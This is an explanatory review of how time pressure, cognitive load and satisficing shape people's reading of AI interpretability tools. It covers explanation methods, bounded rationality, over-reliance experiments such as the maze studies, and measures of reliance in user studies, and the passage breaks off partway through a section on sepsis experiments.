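# How time pressure, cognitive load and satisficing affect the use of AI interpretability tools

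## What do interpretability tools show, and what limits the people who read them?

An interpretability tool is software that shows how an AI model reaches its outputs, using charts, scores, text or views of its internal parts. People want such tools because most current models learn their rules from data, and those rules are often too many and too tangled for anyone to read. A bank may use a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and a hospital may use one to predict which patients will get worse. In both places, people will eventually ask why the model gave the answer it did. An explanation is anything a tool shows them about the model or one of its outputs. Advice is the answer the model recommends, with or without an explanation.

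An explanation helps only if someone reads it, and readers have limited time and attention. Many stop as soon as an answer looks good enough. To study this, some researchers show people explanations, some show them only an AI's advice, and some give them a real time limit. Findings from one kind of study don't necessarily apply to another. For example, a data scientist and a doctor may appear to skim a chart in the same way, even though the data scientist has a free afternoon and the doctor has two minutes left.

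### The main kinds of explanation

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) uses the Titanic passenger list, a dataset often used for practice in machine learning, to introduce the charts that most interpretability tools offer. To predict who survived, the model uses inputs, called features, such as each passenger's age, sex, fare, class of travel and family size.

A global feature importance chart ranks features by their average effect on a model's predictions. If the model makes predictions about passengers, the chart might show that sex has a larger average effect than family size, but it doesn't show how either feature affected the prediction for any one passenger.

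A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction moves as one feature changes. To draw the plot for age, the software sets every passenger's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the model's predictions. Then it does the same for 21, 22 and so on. In symbols,

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ),

where f is the model, v the trial age, n the number of passengers and xᵢ everything else on record about passenger i. The curve is an average, and no single passenger need follow it.

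Feature attributions score each feature by how much it pushed a single prediction up or down. The software usually draws the scores as bars pointing in opposite directions. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this passenger's prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose a model has only two features, class and fare, and predicts a 40% chance of survival on average. Adding only this passenger's class raises the prediction to 70%, adding only the fare raises it to 55%, and adding both raises it to 75%. Class adds 30 points if it enters first and 20 if it enters after the fare, so its score is the average, 25. Fare adds 15 or 5, so its score is 10. The two scores sum to the 35 points between 40 and 75. LIME, another common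 method, makes small changes to the case, records how the model's predictions respond, and fits a simple model to those responses. With either method, the scores divide up credit for the existing prediction and are not a forecast of what would happen if the passenger had paid less.

A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction, for example, "Had the fare been $10, the model would have predicted death."

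Some models need no separate explainer because people can read them directly. Short decision trees are one example, and generalized additive models (GAMs) are another. A GAM computes a score of the form

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(fare) + f₃(class) + …,

with one curve per feature, so the reader can look up the height of each curve and add. Here the curves are the model, whereas SHAP and LIME work from outside on a model that stays closed. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued against after-the-fact explanations in high-stakes settings for this reason: they may not represent faithfully what the model does. But a readable model can also outgrow its readers. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, point out that linear models with many variables and trees with many branches are hard going too, transparent or not.

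With a newer family of tools, researchers search the internal activity of language models, the systems behind chatbots, for patterns that match recognisable concepts.

### A question about one passenger

Kaur and colleagues ask their readers which change would flip a model's prediction that a passenger survived. The passenger was 37 and travelled first class with a family of three, on a fare of $52.55.

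Two of the three candidate changes flip the prediction. Cutting the fare to $10 flips it, as most people would expect, since a cheap ticket suggests a cabin on the lower decks. Raising the family size from three to five also flips it, though fewer people would think of that change. Raising the age from 37 to 70 does not, because travelling first class offsets the added years. Readers could easily get this one wrong, since older passengers were less likely to survive and the age plot seems to show that the change would work.

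The age plot correctly shows the average direction of the effect, but the reader has used it to judge whether a change in age would change the prediction for one particular passenger. The reader could answer that question by checking what else supports that passenger's prediction, or by changing the age and running the model again. Both checks are quick, but a reader who already has an answer that makes sense has no obvious reason to do either, and the wrong answer about age feels no different from the correct one about fare. When Kaur and colleagues gave questions of this sort to 119 practitioners, those with interpretability tools answered faster and less accurately than those without.

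### Who reads explanations

Most tools are made for people like those practitioners, who build models and want to find faults in them. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people involved in this work into model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Builders can usually return to a problem the next day, and they have the skill to test a suspicion by writing code.

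Consumers include professionals who receive advice, such as a doctor with a risk score or a loan officer with a recommended decision. They know the case far better than the model, and somebody is often waiting. Auditors, who are closer to the breakers, read explanations to find out whether a model depends on something it should not, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They may have many models to check before a report is due.

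A finding about one of these groups is weak evidence about another. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which did not test urgent decisions like those in healthcare and aviation because model builders rarely face them.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, originated the idea that people decide within limits of information, time and computing capacity. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that the "economic man" of textbook theory would have to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each action leads to or at least the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations, or can, in choices of any complexity. He wanted to replace this man with a chooser of "limited knowledge and ability". He called this "limited" rationality in the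 paper, and the name "bounded rationality" came later.

Simon's chooser gives each outcome s a value V(s) of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, instead of grading outcomes on a fine scale. The chooser then takes the first action found whose possible outcomes all have the value 1. In Simon's example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers it.

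Simon answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by pointing out that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day then equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing well from then on. But computing that price requires nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without it starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon called the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

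He also tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen further moves allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but searching for a clearly good move rather than the best one cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

In a sequel the next year, Simon turned from the chooser to the environment and used the word "satisfice" for what organisms do instead of optimizing. Satisficing means ending a search at the first option that is good enough by one's own standard. It is neither careless nor random. For someone reading an explanation, the options are possible accounts of what the model did, and the standard is often only that the account makes sense. An account based on the passenger's age meets this standard, and so does one based on the fare, so the reader believes whichever comes to mind first.

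### Time pressure and cognitive load

People often run satisficing together with two other things, partly because all three can end in the same hasty reading.

Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time than the task needs. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), a study with a real time limit but no AI explanations, follows Ordóñez and Benson in distinguishing a time constraint, which is any deadline, from time pressure, which arises only when the deadline causes stress and a need to cope. The researchers based their limits of three, six and nine minutes on earlier work, in which answering a clinical question with a search engine took 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. They expected these limits to create time pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions, respectively.

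Time pressure usually comes from outside the task, such as from a queue, a shift or an experimenter's time limit. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello note in *Time-pressure perception and decision making* that people also set deadlines for themselves.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention. Working memory has to store and process information at the same time. *Measuring Cognitive Load Using In-Game Metrics of a Serious Simulation Game* gives the example of multiplying two-digit numbers, where a person must remember the last result while working out the next step. Adding up eight attribution bars by eye is a similar task.

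*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) reviews the development of cognitive load theory, which distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material, mainly from how many pieces a person must consider together. To see why age does not flip the Titanic prediction, a reader has to hold age, class and the model's threshold in mind at once, and redesigning the chart cannot remove that load. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as a legend on another screen, an unexplained colour code or the same number in three places. Germane load is the effort of building an understanding. More recent versions of the theory treat it more as the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic load than as a further burden. A designer who minimises all effort may therefore cut the effort that builds understanding.

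Time pressure, high cognitive load and satisficing can each occur without the others. An assistant who has ten minutes to attach printed explanations to two hundred loan files by matching their numbers is under time pressure, but each match is easy and there is no search to cut short. A researcher with a free month works out how eight features combine in one prediction and checks every combination. Her cognitive load is high, but she has no deadline and doesn't stop early. A data scientist with a free afternoon opens a feature importance chart, sees the feature he expected at the top, and closes it. He has satisficed, even though looking further would have taken little effort.

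### How one leads to another

Time pressure can raise cognitive load even if the material stays the same. In *Can children and adolescents with ADHD use attention to maintain verbal information in working memory?* the researchers calculate the load of a paced task as

load = time for which the task captures attention ÷ total time available.

If a judgement takes one second and a new one arrives every two seconds, the load is 0.5. If a new one arrives every 1.25 seconds, the load is 0.8, even though the judgements are no harder. This increase follows from how load is calculated, which doesn't show whether the effect carries over from laboratory tasks that last seconds to the minutes someone spends on a chart.

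Cognitive load can also create time pressure. Six minutes may be plenty to read a chart with three bars but far too little for one with thirty.

Time pressure and cognitive load can each lead to satisficing. *A simple satisficing model* describes an experiment in which Caplin and colleagues (2011) tracked people's choices as they searched. Under a time constraint, people tended to take the first option that met their aspiration level. Reutskaja and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes under a strict time limit, with a fine for exceeding it, and found choices only partly consistent with that rule. In a later eye-tracking study, Stüttgen and colleagues (2012) also saw people stop searching at a satisfactory option. These experiments studied ordinary choices without AI, so they support the mechanism but not any particular claim about AI explanations. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision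 making in human and robot active perception* (2024) addresses cognitive load, describing how people drop sources of information or explore only some branches of a decision when searching and computing take too much effort.

Satisficing can still be a reasonable strategy. Payne and colleagues showed in the 1980s that simple rules which ignore part of the information can save a great deal of mental effort with little loss of accuracy, especially under time pressure. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026) still counts their work among the most influential studies of the subject. Under heavy uncertainty, such a rule can even do better than an elaborate one. But the saved effort is only worthwhile if the options that pass the standard are mostly good. A house seller can take an offer of $15,000 at face value, but an account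 of a model can sound right and be wrong, and satisficing has no step for catching that.

### Three ways to go wrong

Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information one sees. For example, a reader might see the downward slope of the age plot first and never go on to consider the passenger's class.

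Over-reliance and automation bias often occur together, but a person can show one without the other. A radiologist who goes back to the scan, remains unsure and accepts the model's wrong answer has over-relied on it without showing automation bias. A colleague who signs off on the model's output without reading it shows automation bias even when the model is right and nobody notices.

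## Why do people stop reading an explanation early?

According to the cost-benefit account from behavioural economics, people make a mental effort only when they expect to benefit from it. A radiologist who signs off on a model's output without reading it may be careless, or may have correctly judged that reading it would take more time than it saves.

### When checking is worth the time

On this account, a reader checks advice if

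(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI's advice is wrong 20% of the time. Reading the explanation takes 2 minutes and lets the reader catch half of the errors, and each missed error wastes 10 minutes. Reading then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 minute on average. Because that is less than the 2 minutes it takes, skipping the explanation is rational, even for a reader who knows that one answer in five is wrong.

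Now suppose that a better display cuts the check to 30 seconds and that the check catches 90% of errors. The expected gain rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes, and the check takes only half a minute, so the reader should check every time, even though the AI is the same. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile falls from 40% to about 6%.

A deadline makes each minute before it more valuable. Suppose a doctor has a full waiting room, and a minute now is worth as much to her as four minutes in the evening, when she would deal with any errors. The 30-second check now takes time worth 2 evening minutes and saves her 1.8, so she skips it. If she also had to correct the errors before the deadline, the time saved would be worth four times as much too, and the deadline would make no difference. On this account, we would expect people to skip checks most often when the check is due now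 and the consequences come later. The consequences may also fall on someone else, as when a loan officer saves time by skipping a check and the mistake harms the applicant.

The rule assumes that spotting an error is as good as fixing it, leaves out checks that cast doubt on correct advice, and depends on the AI's error rate, which most readers can only guess. It also leaves out how readers influence one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation of this influence, with no human participants. Over-reliance rose when the simulated people could see others using advice unchecked, and fell sharply when they could see others checking. Making checks easier did not reduce the losses on its own.

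### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people behave as the cost-benefit account predicts. Across five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only this advice, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The researchers varied the difficulty and the pay but did not study time limits.

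In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10×10 (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard) squares. With advice alone, people accepted wrong exits more often on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. On the hard mazes, drawing the path reduced over-reliance. The estimated difference was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably holds the true value) of 0.89 to 2.76.

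The researchers found no clear difference on the easy and medium mazes. They had predicted this for the easy mazes, reasoning that an explanation saves little effort on a task that is already easy. But the interval for the easy mazes runs from −1.68 to 2.17, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on the hard mazes. The study therefore provides good evidence that explanations help on hard mazes, but much weaker evidence that they make no difference on easy ones.

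The second experiment gives better evidence about why people stop reading. In it, 170 new participants received the same paths in words ("left, up, right, up…"), so the information was the same but took more work to use. On both medium and hard mazes, these participants over-relied on the AI more than those who had seen the path drawn, and they did no better than people with no explanation. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the comparison group came from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

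A follow-up study made checking almost effortless by turning the rest of the AI's path blue if it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was tiny and the study exploratory, but the result suggests that people don't follow advice they can see is wrong.

The researchers then varied the benefit. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less at the higher rate (a difference of 0.93 on the model's scale, interval 0.41 to 1.46). In the fifth, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. The lower offer changed after each choice until the participant was about equally willing to take either option. People gave up about 17 more credits for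 a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. On a medium maze, 19 credits were worth roughly 2 cents.

Effort and pay both changed how often people followed wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that over-reliance is a fixed flaw in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations had not helped in some earlier studies because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories yourself.

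Mazes are a very favourable case, though, because the explanations were perfect and a person who checked was almost certain to find any error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP scores, by contrast, do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. They also note that work with real deadlines may differ, citing Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians had no time for feature-based explanations of individual patients' predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. On the cost-benefit account, those clinicians wanted to settle the chance of error once, in advance, instead of checking every case.

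### Does an explanation have to make the answer checkable?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) builds on this point to argue that, in general, an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. "Helps" here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

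They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only means looking at each link once. Similarly, the AI searches for a path through the maze, and the person can quickly check it.

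Most explanations don't give readers a quick way to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give an example of one that does and one that doesn't. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but a reader would have to finish the review to find that out.

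In the film review, the AI is wrong for a plausible reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time. In the worked example above, both problems make checking less useful, and a reader who has run into them a few times has good reason to stop.

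To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team did outperform both. In the other three, the team also outperformed both, but it did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. One reason to discount the match with the theory is that Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. The failures also cluster in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can verify the answer in advance. The list therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task.

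A better test would start with a prediction made before the results are known. For example, Fok and Weld suggest asking people which of three exits has the shortest path. They predict that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because people still have to find the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory as too narrow. Software computes an explanation from the case's data and the model's prediction, so, as they prove formally, a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. An explanation can therefore help only by getting an imperfect reasoner to use the available information better, and letting the person verify an answer is just one way to do that. For example, a doctor can't use a general summary of the model's accuracy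 to verify its answer for a particular patient, but if the summary shows that the model is unreliable, she may rely more on what she can see for herself.

Their reanalysis of two older experiments gives the objection some support. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights can't help a reader verify an answer. They may have made people read more closely, though the data don't show that. Fok and Weld could reply that their claim is about people with AI help outperforming both people alone and the AI alone, which Lai and Tan's participants didn't do. I think that reply works, but it leaves a much weaker claim than "explanations help only if they allow verification", since many people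 would value a gain of 7 or 10 points.

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to Guo and colleagues, the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people had already taken from the reviews, so someone who skipped them lost very little. This may be common, since Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve decisions.

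None of this shows what explanations do for people who build models. Fok and Weld limit their theory to single decisions and think explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits. Kaur and colleagues tested practitioners doing that sort of work, whose task was to study the explanation itself rather than use it to check an answer.

### Skimming when the AI agrees

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust, and had assumed that participants would read them.

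In their online study, participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using records of the student's grades, family background and tuition debts. For each student, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 73% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw feature attributions, shown as coloured highlights in the student's record, as a bar chart or as text. The analysis covers 283 people, who received no feedback on their answers.

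When the AI agreed with participants' first answer, they spent 54% as long on the final answer as when it disagreed. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this step. Later in the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's record and the AI's advice. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed or ignored the hidden instruction.

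The 87% figure needs careful interpretation. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well and that the test did not measure whether people took the task seriously. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the correct answer and found that the AI agreed. The result shows that people rarely read an explanation closely when they have no reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't measure how many would have missed the instruction if the AI had disagreed.

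The difference in time is also only indirect evidence of skimming. Participants finished faster after agreement in every group, including the one with no explanation to read. Part of the time saved must come from not having to reconsider an answer, and the study cannot separate that part from time saved by skimming.

Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than twenty. People probably answered easy cases quickly and spent longer on hard ones, so this doesn't mean that reading lowers accuracy. But it weakens the idea that fast participants were just clicking through to get paid.

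Close reading did not reliably protect people from bad advice either. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations held attention longest and persuaded people most. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues present these findings as exploratory and ask whether people who never have to record a first answer would behave the same way.

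On the cost-benefit account, agreement matters because the AI's advice is less likely to be wrong when it matches the reader's own first answer. In the study, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people's first answers were wrong 34.5% of the time. If those errors were independent, the advice would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where the two agreed and about 41% of the cases where they disagreed. In the earlier example, the slow check is worthwhile only if the advice has more than a 40% chance of being wrong, so reading the explanation would not be worthwhile after agreement and would be barely worthwhile after disagreement. Real errors probably aren't independent, because some students' records would mislead anyone. If so, agreement is less reassuring than the 16% figure suggests.

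### Satisficing, rational inattention and fast thinking

Several accounts predict that readers will stop early. A reader may weigh the effort of checking further against the benefit and decide to stop. A satisficer stops when she gets the answer she expected, because it meets her standard. Someone who goes with the first answer that comes to mind has no reason to look further. The difference matters to a designer because making the check easier should help a reader who is weighing the effort, but may do nothing for one who never doubted the first answer.

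A reader who satisfices against a fixed standard has nothing left to weigh once the explanation meets it, so she stops reading. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) therefore stresses that satisficing is "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization".

Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, assumes instead that people choose how much information to take in. They maximise

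expected payoff − k × (expected reduction in uncertainty),

where k is the price of attention. Economists usually measure the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If advice is wrong 20% of the time, a reader starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether to accept it. If it is wrong half the time, she starts with a full bit. Unlike the rule at the start of this section, which gives only a yes or a no, rational inattention allows for a partial check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of choosing among about a thousand labels. Working out the right one unaided may cost more than it pays, so a rational person settles for a cheaper and vaguer idea of the answer.

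A reader who weighs effort against likely benefit may also give up before anything makes sense. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models an explanation as a search for something both sides already understand. Each failed attempt suggests they have less in common, so the expected benefit of another attempt falls. Someone who is still confused after looking at a chart twice has reason to expect little from a third look.

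Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). On this view, a reader stops early because System 1 has produced an answer and nothing has prompted System 2 to check it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces one version to the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who proposed in the 1980s that a fast process first selects what to attend to, and a slower one then reasons about what was selected. A reader could therefore think hard about the longest bar in a chart without ever considering the others. The theory remains controversial among psychologists, but it is the basis for cognitive forcing, which tries to engage System 2.

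An experiment could distinguish between these reasons for stopping by showing an explanation one piece at a time and recording where each reader stops. The researchers would ask for a provisional answer after the first piece, and vary both the pay for a correct answer and where the first account that makes sense appears.

If readers have a fixed standard, they should stop at a plausible account wherever it appears, regardless of pay, and keep reading if no account makes sense. Under rational inattention, higher pay should make people read past a plausible account, and repeated confusion should make them quit. If fast thinking is responsible, most final answers should match the provisional ones, and higher pay should make people read more but rarely change their minds unless something makes them doubt their first answer.

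The experiments above come close to this observation but don't make it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell when pay rose, which is evidence against a strictly fixed standard. But Simon never said that aspiration levels stay fixed, and a 50-cent bonus might raise the standard or might equally prompt more deliberate thought. The researchers analysed people's answers but not the point at which people stopped reading. Spillner and colleagues recorded time but not where people looked, and did not vary the pay. Theorists haven't resolved the matter either. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with two systems predict any behaviour that existing models don't.

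## How do user studies measure hurried or shallow use?

Researchers can't observe skimming directly, so they infer it from things they can record, such as how long a person took, where the person looked, or whether the final answer moved towards the AI's advice. All of these can have other explanations. A fast answer may come from an expert, and an answer that matches the advice may be the one the person would have given anyway.

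### Time, effort and understanding

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, yet few researchers in healthcare use it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated AI explanations. Only 12 assessed how quickly people could work, and some of those relied on people's own impressions of their speed.

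A long response time does not show what occupied the person. In a 2024 experiment with fraud analysts, SHAP explanations added about 16 seconds to each decision. Deliberately useless explanations, which pointed to details such as the last two digits of an internet address, added about 11 seconds, although that difference could be due to chance. A reader may also spend a long time on a page because the chart is confusing or the phone rang, so time on a page does not measure cognitive load.

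The standard instrument for measuring cognitive load is NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100. Researchers often average the six ratings, which can hide a change in time pressure, the rating that matters here. If a deadline raises the time-pressure rating by 30 points and changes nothing else, the average goes up by only 5.

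A bigger problem is that ignoring a chart takes no effort, so a low load rating can mean either that the chart was clear or that the person barely looked at it. The rating is a good sign only if the person can also say what the chart showed. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that only 20 of the 82 studies assessed load. Five of these used NASA-TLX, and in nine the researchers wrote their own questionnaires, which makes the results hard to compare.

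Ratings also depend on memory, and a secondary task avoids that by measuring load as it happens. While reading a chart, the person presses a key whenever a tone sounds, and slow or missed presses suggest that little attention is left over. But listening for tones is itself extra work, and some people will neglect the chart to do well on the tones. Researchers also can't tell from slow presses whether the effort went into understanding the explanation or finding the legend.

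Researchers can also put the explanation behind a button, as a hint, and count how often people open it. This records a choice, much like the experiment in which Vasconcelos and colleagues let people give up pay for an explanation. But people may open a hint without reading it, and those who never open one may be cutting corners or may already know the answer. The count is more useful if researchers compare cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong, because someone who opens hints selectively should open more of them when the advice looks doubtful.

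The most direct test is to ask questions about the model and mark the answers, as Kaur and colleagues did with the Titanic passenger. Choosing the questions is difficult, because a reader can answer some, such as "Which feature has the longest bar?", by looking at the chart again, without any idea of how the model behaves. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. They cite a study in which most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret, but the explanations failed to show them how the model worked.

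Researchers rarely test users' understanding directly. Of the 33 healthcare studies that assessed understanding, two used questionnaires to find out how people thought the model worked, and 17 relied only on people's own reports. Such reports are weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Test scores are also limited, since someone who understands the model perfectly may still accept a wrong answer at the end of a shift.

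### How far advice moves an answer

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers usually ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask again. This is the answer-first order. In the advice-first order, participants see the advice before giving any answer.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

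Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI then suggests 60%, and she revises her estimate to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe several ways this formula fails. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. If the pathologist reacts against advice of 60 and drops from 40 to 30, the result is −0.5. If she starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 65, the result is 3.5, although she moved only 7 points. Researchers often trim such values to between 0 and 1, which hides the people who moved away from the advice.

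An alternative always stays in that range:

|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

But it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the advice is 60, moving from 40 up to 45 and moving from 40 down to 30 both give 0.25. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, although going halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. Neither formula accounts for whether the advice was right, so someone who mistakenly moves halfway towards a dangerous dose gets the same score as someone who moves halfway towards a safe one.

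For answers that are simply right or wrong, researchers count two kinds of case separately:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications as safe or risky, and her first answer matches the AI's in 70 of them. In 20 others, she is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 12 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In the last 10, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. Always taking the advice would give her an AI reliance of 1 but a self-reliance of 0, and never taking it would do the reverse, so scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad.

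The same officer seems to rely on the AI much more if researchers count only agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes the agreement fraction, the share of answers that match the advice, from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. If the officer keeps every answer that already matches the AI's, she ends up agreeing with it in 85 of the 100 cases, though she switched in only 15 of the 30 initial disagreements. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the reason for excluding the other 70 cases. When the decisions match from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person recognised good advice or just happened to reach the same answer.

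Setting those 70 aside excludes some shared mistakes that a careful reader of the explanation might have caught. Both ratios also require people to answer before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Twenty of them had participants answer first. Committing to an answer may make people think harder about the advice that follows, so these results may overstate how well people use advice when their software shows it straight away.

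Measures of over-reliance can also rest on very few decisions per person. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw eight reviews under each kind of pressure, and the AI was wrong about four of the eight. People judge about 55% of such reviews correctly unaided, so a typical participant had about two chances per condition to hold firm against wrong advice. With two chances, a person can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Averages over a hundred people can still be informative, but labelling any one participant an over-relier would be risky.

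### Why agreement with wrong advice needs a baseline

A person can agree with wrong advice without having followed it. If the AI gets a yes-or-no question wrong, anyone who also gets it wrong will have given the same answer as the AI.

If people get 40 of 100 cases wrong after seeing wrong advice, and a similar group without AI gets 30 of the same cases wrong, the advice accounts for about 10 of the 40 errors. Reporting 40% over-reliance would therefore overstate its effect. The comparison has to use the same cases because those that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. People's average error rate over all cases would be too low a baseline. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. That increase would raise a baseline of 30 errors to about 38.

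Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's advice but no explanation. Each expert's unaided estimates served as the baseline. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong advice.

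The researchers call this automation bias, but this report calls it over-reliance because one can't tell from a changed answer whether the expert checked. Even the 7% may be too high, because estimates of this kind vary a lot. A pathologist who says 27% today might say 23% in two weeks with no AI involved. The experiment had only one unaided round, so it couldn't measure how often that happens.

### Do ratings or attention track influence?

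Asking people how useful they found an explanation is much easier than any of these methods. Two experiments with intensive-care doctors tested whether the answers are informative. Both concerned treatment for sepsis, where doctors disagree about the right doses, so the researchers could not simply score accuracy.

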